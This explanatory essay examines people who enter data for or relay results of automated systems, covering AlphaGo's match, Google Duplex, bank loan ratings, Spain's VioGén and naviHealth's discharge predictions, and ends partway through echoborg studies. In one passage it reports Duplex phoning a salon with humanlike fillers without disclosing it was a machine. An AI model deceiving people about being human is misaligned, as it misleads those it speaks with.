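# Humans as the interface to automated decisions: entering data, passing on results, and only appearing to be in the loop

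## What an interface role is, and how it differs from being in the loop

A person in an interface role enters information into an automated system for someone else, or tells them its result. Tax advisers, counter clerks, doctors and call-centre agents all do this, and the people they serve often cannot tell how much say these workers have in the result. An unusually pure case was the five-game match of the board game Go in Seoul in March 2016 between Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, sat opposite Lee, read the program's moves off a monitor and placed its stones on the board. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, he transferred moves both to and from the real board, so Lee's moves also reached the program through him.

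The match needed Huang, or someone like him, to place the stones, but he chose none of the moves. Google put the chance of a human playing one of them, move 37 in the second game, at 1 in 10,000. Huang was a strong amateur player and may well have had opinions about the moves, but his opinions did not affect the game.

Lee lost four games to one. In The Korea Herald's *Korean Go master impressed by Google programmer playing for AI*, he recalls that Huang never changed his expression, drank no water and never left for the restroom. He adds, with a laugh, that he had at one point felt Huang "could be the main body of AlphaGo", and he calls the match a game of two against one. Lee formed this impression of Huang, the person he could see, even though he knew AlphaGo was choosing the moves.

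### Nine jobs for a human beside an algorithm

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the US law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price treat the interface role as one of nine jobs a person might do alongside an algorithm. They criticize lawmakers who insert a human into an automated process without working out what that human is there to do.

On their account, a person in an interface role helps someone else interact with the system. A customer service representative or a tax adviser can enter a client's information into a specialised program, suggest alternatives when a choice comes up, and explain the program's jargon and conclusions. A doctor can turn a patient's vague description of symptoms into the formal medical terms that a program accepts. The reason for using a person is often mundane, since it may be easier, cheaper or faster than building an interface that ordinary people can use.

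The other eight roles are these:

- Corrective: the person fixes the system's errors, adjusts for circumstances it did not take into account, or counteracts its bias.
- Resilience: the person acts as a backstop when the system fails.
- Justificatory: the person gives reasons for a decision, so that someone on the receiving end can live with it or work out how to contest it.
- Dignitary: the person's involvement shows respect to someone whom a purely automated process would treat as an object.
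- Accountability: the person bears the legal or moral responsibility, sometimes as what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.
- Stand-in: the person's presence demonstrates that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it helps.
- Friction: the person slows the system down, for instance by having to approve each trade that a high-speed trading program proposes.
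- Warm body: the person is there because the job is worth protecting, whatever they add to the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and one person may fill several of these roles at once. The roles require quite different powers. Someone whose job is to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who genuinely justifies a decision needs insight into how the machine reached it, but not the ability to alter it. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a "mere powerless presence" may be enough to absorb liability. The interface role, as described, also requires little power, only access to the system and to the affected person, meaning the person about whom the system makes its decision.

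Crootof and colleagues call the interface role "something of an edge case" in their typology of roles for humans in the loop. They define a human in the loop broadly, as any individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. The person need not be effective, so a supervisor who approves every result without reading it still counts. But somebody who only types in the facts or reads out the answer may have no part in the decision. Crootof and colleagues keep the role on the list because the affected person may *think* the human is in the loop, and that belief alone can make a system more intuitive to use or its results more palatable. They note that the human interface may then also be doing some justificatory work.

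An inattentive supervisor differs only slightly from a relay, a person who passes on a result without changing its content. The supervisor must still approve the result before the process can continue, while a relay may become involved only when there is nothing left to approve.

### What puts a person in the loop

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) uses a stricter definition of being in the loop. It describes systems in which a machine first sorts cases and a human then has "some degree of meaningful influence", up to and including override, over what happens in particular cases. By this definition, a supervisor who signs forms but cannot affect any result is out of the loop.

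Influence can still be modest. It may be largely procedural, as when an official moves a case up or back in a queue or decides which cases deserve more of an institution's resources. It may be power over the outcome itself, such as granting or denying a benefit. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also count power over how the outcome is justified, which is more surprising, because a person could have that power and be unable to change anything the affected person receives. All of these involve discretion in a case that has a concrete impact on a specific person. That person can also be the human in the loop. The pilots in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, who tried to override the aircraft's software, were the affected people and also appeared to be the ones with the power to intervene.

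The definition deliberately excludes many people. Programmers, product designers and those who supervise a system's training all shape what it does, but they are not in the loop, because they exercise no discretion over a particular case. According to Leiden University (2016), Huang had entered his own Go program, AjaGo, in the Computer Olympiad ten years earlier, and he went on to develop AlphaGo with his colleagues at DeepMind. He had probably done more to shape AlphaGo's play than almost anyone else in the building, but even this work did not put him in the loop. He had done it before the game began, and at the board he only relayed AlphaGo's moves.

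Crootof and colleagues think that any definition of a human in the loop that covers only the individual decision is misleading, including their own. People choose the design, select the training data, frame the question and carry out the conclusion, so a system with nobody "in the loop" still depends on many human choices. They also point out that whether a human is in the loop depends on how one describes the task. If a lift's task is to move between floors on request, no human is in the loop now that the operator has gone. If the task includes calling the lift and deciding which floor to go to, the passenger does most of the thinking and the machine carries out the order.

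This objection is strong for a regulator deciding whom to regulate, because the person who could most easily prevent a harm may be an engineer who never sees a case. It has less force for an affected person at a counter, who can't ask the engineer. The narrower definition fits what she wants to know, which is whether the human in front of her can do anything about her case.

### Being in the loop and seeming to be

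She can see or hear a human, but she has to guess what part that human plays in the decision, and she may guess wrong. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues built their article around this problem. Most earlier writing asked whether a human *is* in the loop. They also asked whether a human *appears* to be, and crossed the two questions in a table. The table below gives their name for each of the four cells and one of their examples.

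| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging technology | Skeuomorphic humanity: a motor-vehicle clerk delivers a refusal and has no authority to make an exception |
| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation: a delivery robot seems to find its own way while remote workers direct it | Full automation: a lottery picks a winner |

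In manifest humanity and full automation, appearance matches fact. The other two cells need more explanation.

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of a thing after the original reason for the feature has gone. For example, phone cameras make a shutter click because people are used to hearing it, even though there is no shutter. Skeuomorphic humanity extends the idea to human involvement. The obvious example is a chatbot that passes for a person, but the more important one for interface roles is a real person with no power over the result. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe such a person as "an ornamental aspect of the system's interface".

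Faux automation is the reverse, in which people make decisions behind something that looks like a machine. The robot in the table is the Kiwibot, a four-wheeled food-delivery robot tested at the University of California, Berkeley. Workers in Colombia sent it directions every five to ten seconds. The Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton, is a much older example. Unlike Huang, who sat in full view and chose no moves, the Turk's human player chose every move while hidden inside the cabinet.

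Huang belongs under full automation in the table, although he sat at the board throughout and moved the pieces. The point of the match was that a program was playing, and the audience knew it. So an interface role does not by itself mislead anyone. It becomes skeuomorphic humanity when the affected person believes that the human could have decided otherwise. Lee's joke about the "main body" suggests that this belief can start easily, even in someone who knows a program is deciding.

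#### Google Duplex in two cells at once

Google Duplex, an assistant that telephones businesses on a user's behalf, has occupied both of the misaligned cells. When Google demonstrated it in May 2018 by having it book a haircut, it was an example of skeuomorphic humanity, because its voice had pauses and "mm-hmm"s and it did not tell the person who answered that they were talking to a machine. After an outcry, Google announced that a later version would identify itself.

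A year later it turned out that some of the callers were people. Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) reports figures that Google had confirmed to the New York Times. About 25 percent of calls started with a human in a call centre, and 15 percent needed a human to intervene. SlashGear's *Google Duplex Often Uses Humans To Make Its Calls* specifies that the 15 percent is a share of the calls that the AI began, which makes it about 11 percent of all calls. In total, a human took part in roughly 36 percent of calls, and the machine handled about 64 percent alone.

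Google also said that a bot conducts about 75 percent of calls, according to Android Authority (2019). That matches the share of calls the bot started, which is higher than the share it finished without help. The newspaper's own trial had a worse result for Google, since people completed three of the four successful bookings, but four bookings are far too few to disprove the company's numbers. Engadget adds that in one of the cases, Duplex did not appear to notice the cues that a reservation was available.

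The two misalignments affected different people. Faux automation misled a diner who asked for a table and assumed that software was making the call when a person was. The employee who answered the phone in the 2018 demonstration heard what sounded like a person, and so was misled by skeuomorphic humanity. By 2019 Duplex was announcing at the start of each call that it was an automated booking service. This did not help the diner. It should have solved the problem for the employee, although SlashGear notes that restaurant staff still found Duplex lifelike and convincing.

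Brennan-Marquez and colleagues expected both kinds of mismatch to be common beyond Google. Where full automation is possible, the absence of people puts some users off, so companies and agencies have an incentive to make it look as if people are involved. Developers who can't yet fully automate a task have an incentive to promise full automation anyway and have hidden workers do the rest.

### Holding the output fixed

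A person who handles a system's output is in the loop if, given the same output, a different judgment on their part could change the outcome for the affected person. If the outcome would be the same whatever they thought of the case, they have only an interface role. The European data-protection guidance that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite makes a similar distinction, calling for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

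Huang's case shows how to read the word "judgment". He could have changed the game by putting a stone on the wrong point, but that would have been either a mistake in carrying out AlphaGo's choice or sabotage. Even if he had thought a move was terrible, his job was to play it, so he fails the test.

A desk clerk at a housing office sees on screen that an application has failed. If the clerk can only read out the refusal, replacing them with someone more sympathetic would not change the outcome, and the clerk is a relay. If the clerk may refer doubtful cases to a supervisor or move urgent ones up the queue, the applicant's prospects depend on which clerk she gets, because one would refer the same case and another would not. A clerk with these powers is in the loop, though with limited influence, and may seem to the applicant no different from a relay.

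Whether a doctor is in the loop depends on which decision one asks about. Two doctors can look at the same computer-assisted scan and reach different diagnoses, so a doctor who uses imaging software this way is in the loop. Crootof and colleagues also imagine a physician who delivers momentous news that an algorithm alone has produced. A kind doctor and a brusque one will give the patient very different experiences, but the finding will be the same. Both situations could easily occur in a single appointment, where the doctor has no say over a risk score but a great deal of say over what to prescribe because of it. As with the lift, the test has to be applied to one decision at a time.

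A doctor may also be a translator, someone who rewords a result, selects from it or explains it. The definition of being in the loop in *Strange Loops* includes influence over how an outcome is justified, so a doctor who chose the reasons but could not change the result might meet it. The test here is stricter, and the doctor would fail it if the patient's outcome stayed the same. The stricter test seems better for someone who wants to know whether arguing will help. The choice of words can still matter, since an explanation may lead a patient to make a different decision of her own.

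Whether a customer hears a human voice does not show whether a human is in the loop. A call-centre agent who reads out an automated refusal, with no power to waive or escalate anything, is outside the loop, although the customer can hear that she is human. When workers took over Duplex calls, the diner had no idea that they existed, yet they were in the loop. Given the same information from the assistant, the booking could still depend on how they dealt with the restaurant, for example on whether they caught a hint that a table was free.

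The test has two limits. A person who agrees with the system every time may still pass, as long as the outcome would have changed if they had taken a different view of some case. The test also holds the system's output fixed, so it doesn't capture anything that happened before the output was produced. For example, a clerk who chose which box to tick on an applicant's form may have had a large effect on that output.

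The answers also aren't always a simple yes or no. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues concede in a footnote that their table leaves out some real-life complexity, because both of its dimensions come in degrees. For example, an agent who may refund a small fee but not reopen an account has a little discretion, so the answer is "yes" for the fee and "no" for the account. With Duplex, human involvement varied from call to call. Most calls were made without a human, but about a quarter involved one from the start, so an average over all the calls would describe neither group.

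Appearance, like discretion, is a matter of degree. People may correctly recognise that a human is present and misunderstand only the human's role, as when a customer pleads with an agent who has no power to help her. Users may also differ in how well they understand the same system. A regular caller who has learned what the agents can and cannot do belongs in a different row of the table from a first-time caller, even if both talk to the same agent.

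## Entering information on someone else's behalf

Before a system can assess a case, someone often has to listen to the affected person, work out which parts of their account the system can record, and type them in. Whoever enters the information can determine the outcome without handling the system's output.

### From an account to a score

Suppose a delivery driver applies to rent a flat. A clerk at the letting agency types her details into a screening program, which passes applicants who score 50 or more. The clerk can't change the score or make an exception.

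The driver first explains that she earned €1,200 a month from January to June and €1,600 a month from July to December, after she picked up a regular contract. She has an income statement to prove it. She adds that her brother has offered to cover the rent if she ever falls short.

The program has a box for monthly income, but none for the brother's offer of help or the contract that explains why her earnings rose. Both are left out, however carefully the clerk listens.

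The clerk now has to turn twelve monthly figures into one. The average is €1,400 for the whole year and €1,600 for the last six months, which is also what she earns now. The box is labelled only "monthly income". The clerk could defend entering €1,400 because the good half-year might not last, or €1,600 because it reflects the current contract.

The program stores the number the clerk types but not the reasoning behind it. If the program gives every applicant 20 points plus one point for each €50 of monthly income, an entry of €1,400 produces a score of 48 and an entry of €1,600 produces a score of 52. With a cutoff between those scores, whether the applicant gets the flat depends on how the clerk reads her statement. If she complains about a refusal, the agency can correctly show her that the income on file matches her own documents.

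Once the score is 48, the clerk fails the fixed-output test, because the clerk's opinion of the driver can't get her the flat. The agency will also have no record of the clerk overriding a result, because the clerk never has. Finding the clerk's influence requires holding the driver's account fixed instead of the score, and asking whether another clerk would have entered something different.

This influence matters only near the pass mark, since an applicant whose two readings scored 70 and 74 would get the flat from either clerk. A clerk who doesn't know how the program calculates the score still affects the result, but can't tell which reading will help unless the program shows the score immediately and allows another attempt. The clerk can then enter €1,400, see a 48, and try €1,600.

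In Los Angeles, a system ranks homeless people for housing. One algorithm scores applicants on their answers to a standard questionnaire, and another matches them with available homes. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) discuss the case in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, drawing on interviews by Virginia Eubanks. Although the questionnaire was standard, the agencies that collected the answers had different ideas about how to record them. Their workers judged the same applicants differently, based partly on the applicants' attitude and partly on the workers' own views of how the system ought to work. The interviews don't show how many rankings this changed.

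Pääkkönen and colleagues explain this with the work of Michel Crozier, who studied rigid bureaucracies. At a state-owned French industrial monopoly, rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they had a great deal of power over how the factories ran. On this view, automating a decision moves discretion to the tasks that remain hard to automate, which often include collecting the data. If that is right, an organisation that forbids its staff to change the output should expect their role in entering the data to become more important.

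### Loan officers who tried again

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies consumer loans at a European bank that granted them purely on "hard" information, such as income and debts. Loan officers entered the customer's details, and the bank's software combined them with other data, including an external credit score, into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The software rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection or add a personal impression of the customer, but they could change the figures and ask for a new rating.

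They also had a reason to, because an officer's bonus could reach 25 percent of their fixed salary and depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The fee for a successful application was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one notch, so officers gained most by getting the customer past the cut-off. The risk was modest because the bank checked the paperwork for only a random sample of loans, and only after granting them.

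The study covers 242,011 applications that 5,634 officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The officers requested 442,255 ratings, or 1.83 per application. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application and deleted the rest. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier attempts because one rarely used risk-management system had archived them all, which most of the officers didn't know.

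One application from May 2009 illustrates what the archive contained. A customer wanted to borrow €4,000, and the officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and existing debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, one notch short of the cut-off. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which changed the rating to 11, a pass. The officer then seems to have had second thoughts, rejecting the application by hand and raising the debts to €19,000. The application failed again. The officer returned the debts to €10,000 and booked the loan. The official record contained only one entry, with an acceptable rating and no override.

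Few cases are so blatant, so the study also looked for manipulation across many applications, using a change the bank made during the financial crisis. On 1 January 2009, the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Before the change, applications first rated 14, which passed, averaged 2.09 attempts, while those first rated 15, which failed, averaged 3.23. After the change, the jump appeared at the new cut-off, with an average of 1.93 attempts for applications first rated 11 and 2.76 for those first rated 12.

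This alone doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because an honest officer might recheck the figures after a rejection and find a real mistake. But honest corrections should make the ratings more accurate, so customers whose files were corrected should be no more likely to default than others with the same rating. Berg and colleagues therefore compared how many borrowers in each group defaulted within twelve months.

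| Loans | Default rate after one or two attempts | Default rate after more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All loans, before January 2009 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Loans rated exactly at the cut-off of 14, before January 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| All loans, from January 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Loans rated exactly at the cut-off of 11, from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

When the researchers examined each rating separately, the gap was statistically significant only at the cut-off, where an extra attempt could turn a rejection into a loan. After they controlled for differences between loans, customers and officers, an increase of one standard deviation (1.63) in the number of attempts was associated with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. Since 2.49 percent of all loans defaulted, that is a relative increase of 12 to 16 percent.

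The details also fit manipulation better than correction. Loans defaulted more often when the officer had made the attempts in quick succession, and when the officer had lowered the customer's recorded costs or debts. An officer can hide a debt by leaving it out, whereas extra income needs a supporting document. The first rating a customer received predicted default better than any improvement the officer made afterwards.

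Most of the borrowers who got through this way did not default in the first year, including about 88 percent of those in the worst group in the table. Some were presumably decent risks who benefited from the officer's manipulation, since the rule would have turned them away. But in the later journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues describe manipulation as widespread among the officers and estimate that the incentives behind it reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

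The officers were unusually well placed to aim for a particular result, because they saw each result and could try again. Many people who enter data get only one attempt or never learn where the cut-off is. This makes it harder for them to aim for a result, but they can still cause one, as the delivery driver's case illustrates.

### Police officers and VioGén

Police officers enter the information in VioGén, the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for cases of partner violence, and a wrong result can lead to a woman's death. The system was introduced in 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Baena (2026), in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*, reports 111,166 active cases in September 2026.

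When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer questions her and fills in a form. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) describes 35 risk indicators on the form, such as the use of a weapon, death threats and extreme jealousy. *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género* (San Martín Segura, 2023) counts 39 in the same version. For each indicator, the officer chooses "yes", "no" or "not known". The software adds up the weights of the indicators present and assigns one of five risk levels. At the time of both works, these were "unappreciated", low, medium, high and extreme. The level sets the minimum the police must do. A woman at low risk may get phone calls or visits, while one at extreme risk gets permanent protection.

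A single answer can move a woman from one risk level to another. In version 4.0 of the form, whose thresholds Eticas reproduces, a total above 9.353 meant low risk and a total above 21.886 meant medium risk. A mental or psychiatric disorder in the aggressor added 3 to the total. A woman whose other answers add up to 20 is rated low risk if the officer ticks "no" for a disorder. If the officer ticks "yes", her total is 23 and she is rated medium risk, which brings occasional checks at her home and workplace. She may have said that the aggressor becomes frightening when he stops taking his pills. The officer has to decide whether that is a disorder, and the woman may not know that the officer is making that decision.

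Until 2015, officers graded how strongly each indicator was present, from low to extreme. According to San Martín Segura, the ministry replaced this scale with the current options to make the form more objective. Officers still judge whether an indicator is present, but the form no longer distinguishes a mild case from an extreme one. The Basque police use a separate, looser tool, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, it leaves a lot of room for officers' personal opinions.

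Much can go wrong before the officer records an answer. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the process, and over 80 percent of them described problems with the questionnaire. The police normally go through it when the woman files her complaint, often just after an attack. One woman had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another called it "a cloudy moment with absurd questions". About a third of the women never learned what risk level they had received.

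The officer on duty could matter even more than the questions. One woman said the police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her own country. She travelled to another city, where officers took the complaint and the system rated her at high risk. A second woman waited at the station until four in the morning for the shift to change because the first officer had called her a liar.

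These interviews are good evidence that such things happen, but they don't reliably show how often, because the women came through a survivors' foundation and, as Eticas warns, are not a representative sample. Eticas goes too far in treating the complaints as proof that the inputs were poor or biased in 80 percent of cases, since a woman can find a question confusing and still have the right answer recorded. To measure the errors, somebody would have to compare completed forms with recordings of the police interviews, or have two officers code the same interview separately.

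The government has since changed the form. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes VioGén 2, which the government announced in January 2025. The software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and the police must enter more information about her. RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister announced a new police assessment within VioGén 2, with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. Two days later, Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026) reported that the ministry was still preparing the protocol and that the next government would have to put it into effect.

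The new indicators should help with one kind of loss. Women and lawyers had complained to Eticas that the form gave too little weight to psychological abuse and to newer kinds of harassment, such as stalking through social media. An officer can't record what the form has no question for, just as the clerk had nowhere to record the driver's brother. But each new question also requires somebody to make a new judgment, such as how much control over a woman's bank account counts as "economic control".

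#### What the acceptance rate leaves out

Once the score appears, officers may raise it if they think it is too low, but they may not lower it. The figure usually cited is that they leave it unchanged in 95 percent of cases. Eticas takes this number from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Zurita Bayona, whose data on the protocol, according to San Martín Segura, run only to December 2013. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), officials gave the New York Times about the same figure a decade later, but it is unclear whether anyone had measured it again. The figure may not apply to VioGén 2.

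The figure worries people because of cases like Lobna Hemid's. She went to the police in Madrid in 2022, and Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes the newspaper's account of what happened. An officer clicked through the 35 questions, the software returned a low risk, and the police accepted it. Hemid went home without further protection, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. The newspaper also looked at a judicial review of 98 killings of women VioGén had assessed, and found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

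That is 56 percent of the killings, but about 85 percent of the women with active cases in late 2024 were in the lower-risk groups, so women rated at higher risk were killed disproportionately often. The comparison is rough, since the killings happened over many years, but it suggests that the score carries some information. We also cannot tell from the 55 cases where the process failed. A woman may have left something out, the officer may have ticked the wrong box, the weights may have been poor, or the officer may have accepted a score that they should have raised.

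Eticas concludes from the 95 percent figure that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. This plausibly describes what happens after the score appears, especially as officers reportedly relied on the score even more when the pandemic increased their workload. It is less convincing as a description of the whole process, because an officer has already made some 35 judgments by then. If the score agrees with the officer's own view of the case, the officer may be deferring to the software, or the two may agree because the officer's view influenced the answers entered.

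The ban on lowering a score has a similar gap. It is meant to stop sceptical officers from understating a woman's risk, but it applies only to the software's output. An officer who thinks she is exaggerating can answer "no" to the doubtful questions, and the software will produce a lower score. None of the research described here shows that officers do this on purpose, and a sincere officer with a strict idea of what counts as a threat would have the same effect. Either way, the officer would have lowered a score that officers are not allowed to lower, and the ministry's statistics would count the case among the 95 percent in which the officer left the score unchanged.

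## Passing on a result unchanged

A relay is a person who delivers a system's result without changing it, like the motor-vehicle clerk in *Strange Loops*. A driver trying to register her car shows the clerk her insurance card on her phone. The rules require a paper card, so the clerk tells her that the registration can't go through and that the office makes no exceptions.

Because a person delivered the news, the driver may think a good argument or enough emotion could change the answer. She tries both, but the clerk isn't allowed to waive the requirement and tells her so.

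Someone who relays a result may know little more than the person it affects. The screen might show only that an application has failed and a short reason. The clerk can read out the reason, say which document is missing and explain how to appeal. If the driver asks why a phone won't do, the clerk may have to guess. If she asks for an exception, the clerk can sympathise, repeat the rule or send her to someone else, but she still won't have her registration.

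A helpful clerk can still save her a good deal of trouble, for example by mentioning that the library next door has a printer. She may then get her registration that afternoon. But the clerk has only helped her meet the rule and has no more power over it than before, so if the printer is broken, she goes home without a registration.

Connecticut later relaxed its paperwork requirements, and drivers there can now show a digital card. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues remark that this made the system more forgiving but no more human, since the clerks gained no discretion. Clerks may not even be able to report how many people bring the wrong sort of card. If they have nowhere to record an objection, it is lost, as was the offer of help from the delivery driver's brother.

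### Why organisations keep relays

A clerk who passes on refusals can cope with people who have no phone, speak little English or have brought the wrong form. An organisation could send its refusals by letter or put them on a website instead, but a website that coped equally well might cost a lot to build.

People also know how to deal with a clerk at a counter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues compare this familiarity to a story about cake mix, which they admit may be apocryphal. In the story, General Mills sold a mix that needed only water, and it sold badly until the company removed the dried egg and had bakers add fresh eggs. The extra step wasn't technically necessary, but it made people feel that they had really baked a cake. A clerk may do something similar for a computerised office, perhaps only until the public gets used to dealing with the computer directly.

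Some people who now only pass on results used to make the decisions themselves. Crootof and colleagues note that a person's discretion depends on how the organisation is structured, what resources it provides and how much power the person has within it, all of which can change while the job title stays the same. Rules can also reduce discretion without a computer. Workers' compensation tables in the United States fix the amount payable for an injury, which leaves no room to adjust it for the individual. Mandatory sentencing laws similarly constrained judges, although later court decisions restored much of their discretion.

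### naviHealth's predicted discharge dates

Targets, like rules, can narrow a job. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages patients' care after they leave hospital. It works for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run but taxpayer-funded alternative to the public insurance scheme for older Americans. According to Ross and Herman's (2023) investigation for the health news site STAT, the company's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. It produces a six-page report that includes an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

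The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she was in extreme pain and couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, a medical director at naviHealth had cited the 16.6 days and asserted that she had recovered enough for her coverage to end. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that it owed her thousands of dollars.

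This case alone doesn't show whether the medical director deferred to the estimate or would have reached the same view without it. The complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al* (2023), filed that November over UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, alleges that the company deliberately limited its employees' freedom to deviate from the model. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth set targets for keeping nursing facility stays within 1 percent of the days the model projected.

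One percent of a projected 16.6-day stay is only about four hours. If the target applies to an average over many patients, an employee has slightly more room. Twenty projected stays of 15 days each total 300 days, which leaves a margin of three days. The employee could let one patient stay three days longer, but would then have to hold the other 19 to their projections or send somebody home early to offset any further extension.

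An employee with such a target can still change an outcome, so they aren't automatically a relay under the fixed-output test. But every extension counts against them. If they decide they can't risk missing the target, they will pass on the projected date whatever they think the patient needs, and a colleague with the opposite opinion would give the patient the same date.

naviHealth told STAT that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". The company said that it bases these on Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan, and that the prediction is a guide to the care a patient may need. This could be true even if the targets existed. A person could make every decision and cite the proper criteria, while the target limited which decisions they felt able to make. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a nonprofit that has reviewed such denials, says that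 the supposed suggestion ends up being "a hard-and-fast rule".

Ross and Herman also report that the plan or an independent body eventually reverses most denials of skilled nursing care. This suggests many denials would be reversed if someone reviewed them, although people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't.

#### A daughter's hundred phone calls

Holly Hennessy dealt with people who only passed on the result after a decision like this about her mother, Dolores Millam. Millam had broken her leg, and her doctor had told her to keep off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted that she would need 15 days in a nursing home. A couple of days after the predicted date, she received notice that UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying.

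Hennessy says she made about 100 phone calls to find out why this was happening and where her mother could go. She tried to reason with people and get explanations, but ended up talking to someone in the Philippines. She calls it "simply a process thing to them".

Her mother's first two appeals failed. A judge finally ruled that the treatment should be paid for in full, after a stay of nearly three months that had cost almost $40,000. During her calls, Hennessy heard about the organisation that took on the case, but nobody she reached seems to have been able to restore the payments.

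The patient may also hear much less than the system produced. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents patients in Wisconsin, says nobody shows her clients the algorithm's report and she often finds it only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth says it routinely shares the findings with doctors and patients, if not the report itself. A patient who hears only that she no longer qualifies cannot object that the model compared her with much healthier people.

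### Repeating a chatbot's words

Hennessy could tell that the people on the phone weren't really considering her mother's care. Listeners may find it harder to tell when the person passing on a result speaks naturally and nobody explains that they are only passing it on. Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, social psychologists at the London School of Economics, investigated this by having a person repeat a chatbot's words aloud.

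Corti and Gillespie adapted a technique that Stanley Milgram, best known for his obedience experiments, had tried in the late 1970s. Milgram had people repeat whatever a hidden speaker said through an earpiece. He called the combination a "cyranoid", after Cyrano de Bergerac, who gives a more handsome man the words to woo Roxane. Corti and Gillespie replaced the hidden speaker with a chatbot and called the result an "echoborg".

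In most of their experiments, a researcher in the next room listened to the participant through a hidden microphone and typed the words into the chatbot. The researcher read the reply aloud to a trained student, who heard it through a concealed earpiece and repeated it. Like Aja Huang at the Go board, the student chose none of the content, although she supplied her own facial expressions and gestures.

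#### The three studies of 2015

*A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) reports three studies. The first was a Turing test, in which an interrogator communicates with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Forty-one pairs of people took part, with one member of each pair as the interrogator and the other as the human to be identified. The machine was a chatbot called Cleverbot.

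The interrogators typed messages to both Cleverbot and a hidden person for ten minutes. Twenty-one of them read the replies on a screen. The other 20 heard the replies from two women sitting opposite, one repeating Cleverbot's words and the other repeating the hidden person's. The researchers told these 20 that neither woman would say anything of her own.

All 21 interrogators who read the replies identified the human, as did 18 of the 20 who heard them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the interrogators gave Cleverbot an average of 4.05 out of 10 for seeming human when a woman spoke its words, compared with 2.14 when the words appeared on a screen, even though they knew she was only repeating them. The hidden person's average did not differ significantly between the two conditions. It was 8.15 when the words were spoken and 8.76 when they appeared on the screen.

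In the second study, 58 people each talked to a single partner. The researchers told them beforehand that the partner would either produce a chatbot's words or be a person imitating a chatbot, and asked them afterwards which it had been. The words always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 people who read them on a screen, 11 thought a person had been imitating a chatbot. Of the 28 who met the student face to face, 22 thought so, which means they took the words to be her own despite the warning.

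The 41 participants in the third study got no warning and expected a ten-minute chat with another participant. The researchers used three chatbots, Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose. Of the 21 participants who read the replies on a screen, 14 said afterwards that they felt they had been talking to a computer or robot. Only 3 of the 20 who met the student said this, but 15 of those 20 suspected that she had been acting or giving scripted answers.

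They also rated their comfort in the conversation lower, at an average of 3.44 out of 10, compared with 5.52 for the people who used a screen. Although few of them suspected a machine, they rated the student no more human-like than the other group rated its unseen partner (2.70 against 2.95).

A companion paper on this experiment, Corti and Gillespie's *Offscreen and in the chair next to you* (2015), lists the words participants used to describe their partners. Those who had read the replies often chose "computer", "robotic" or "mechanical". Those who had met the student were more likely to call her "awkward", "shy" or "introverted", and three described her as autistic. They had mistaken the chatbots' failings for her personality. Someone who gets a nonsensical answer from a call-centre agent could likewise conclude that the agent is stupid or cold.

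#### Asking what she meant

Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, measured how often listeners asked what a baffling answer meant instead of letting it pass. They independently varied whether Cleverbot's words came from the student or a screen and whether the researchers had said in advance that a chatbot was supplying them. The details are in Corti's doctoral thesis, *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (2015). The 108 participants each talked for ten minutes, and the analysis covered 3,612 turns by Cleverbot.

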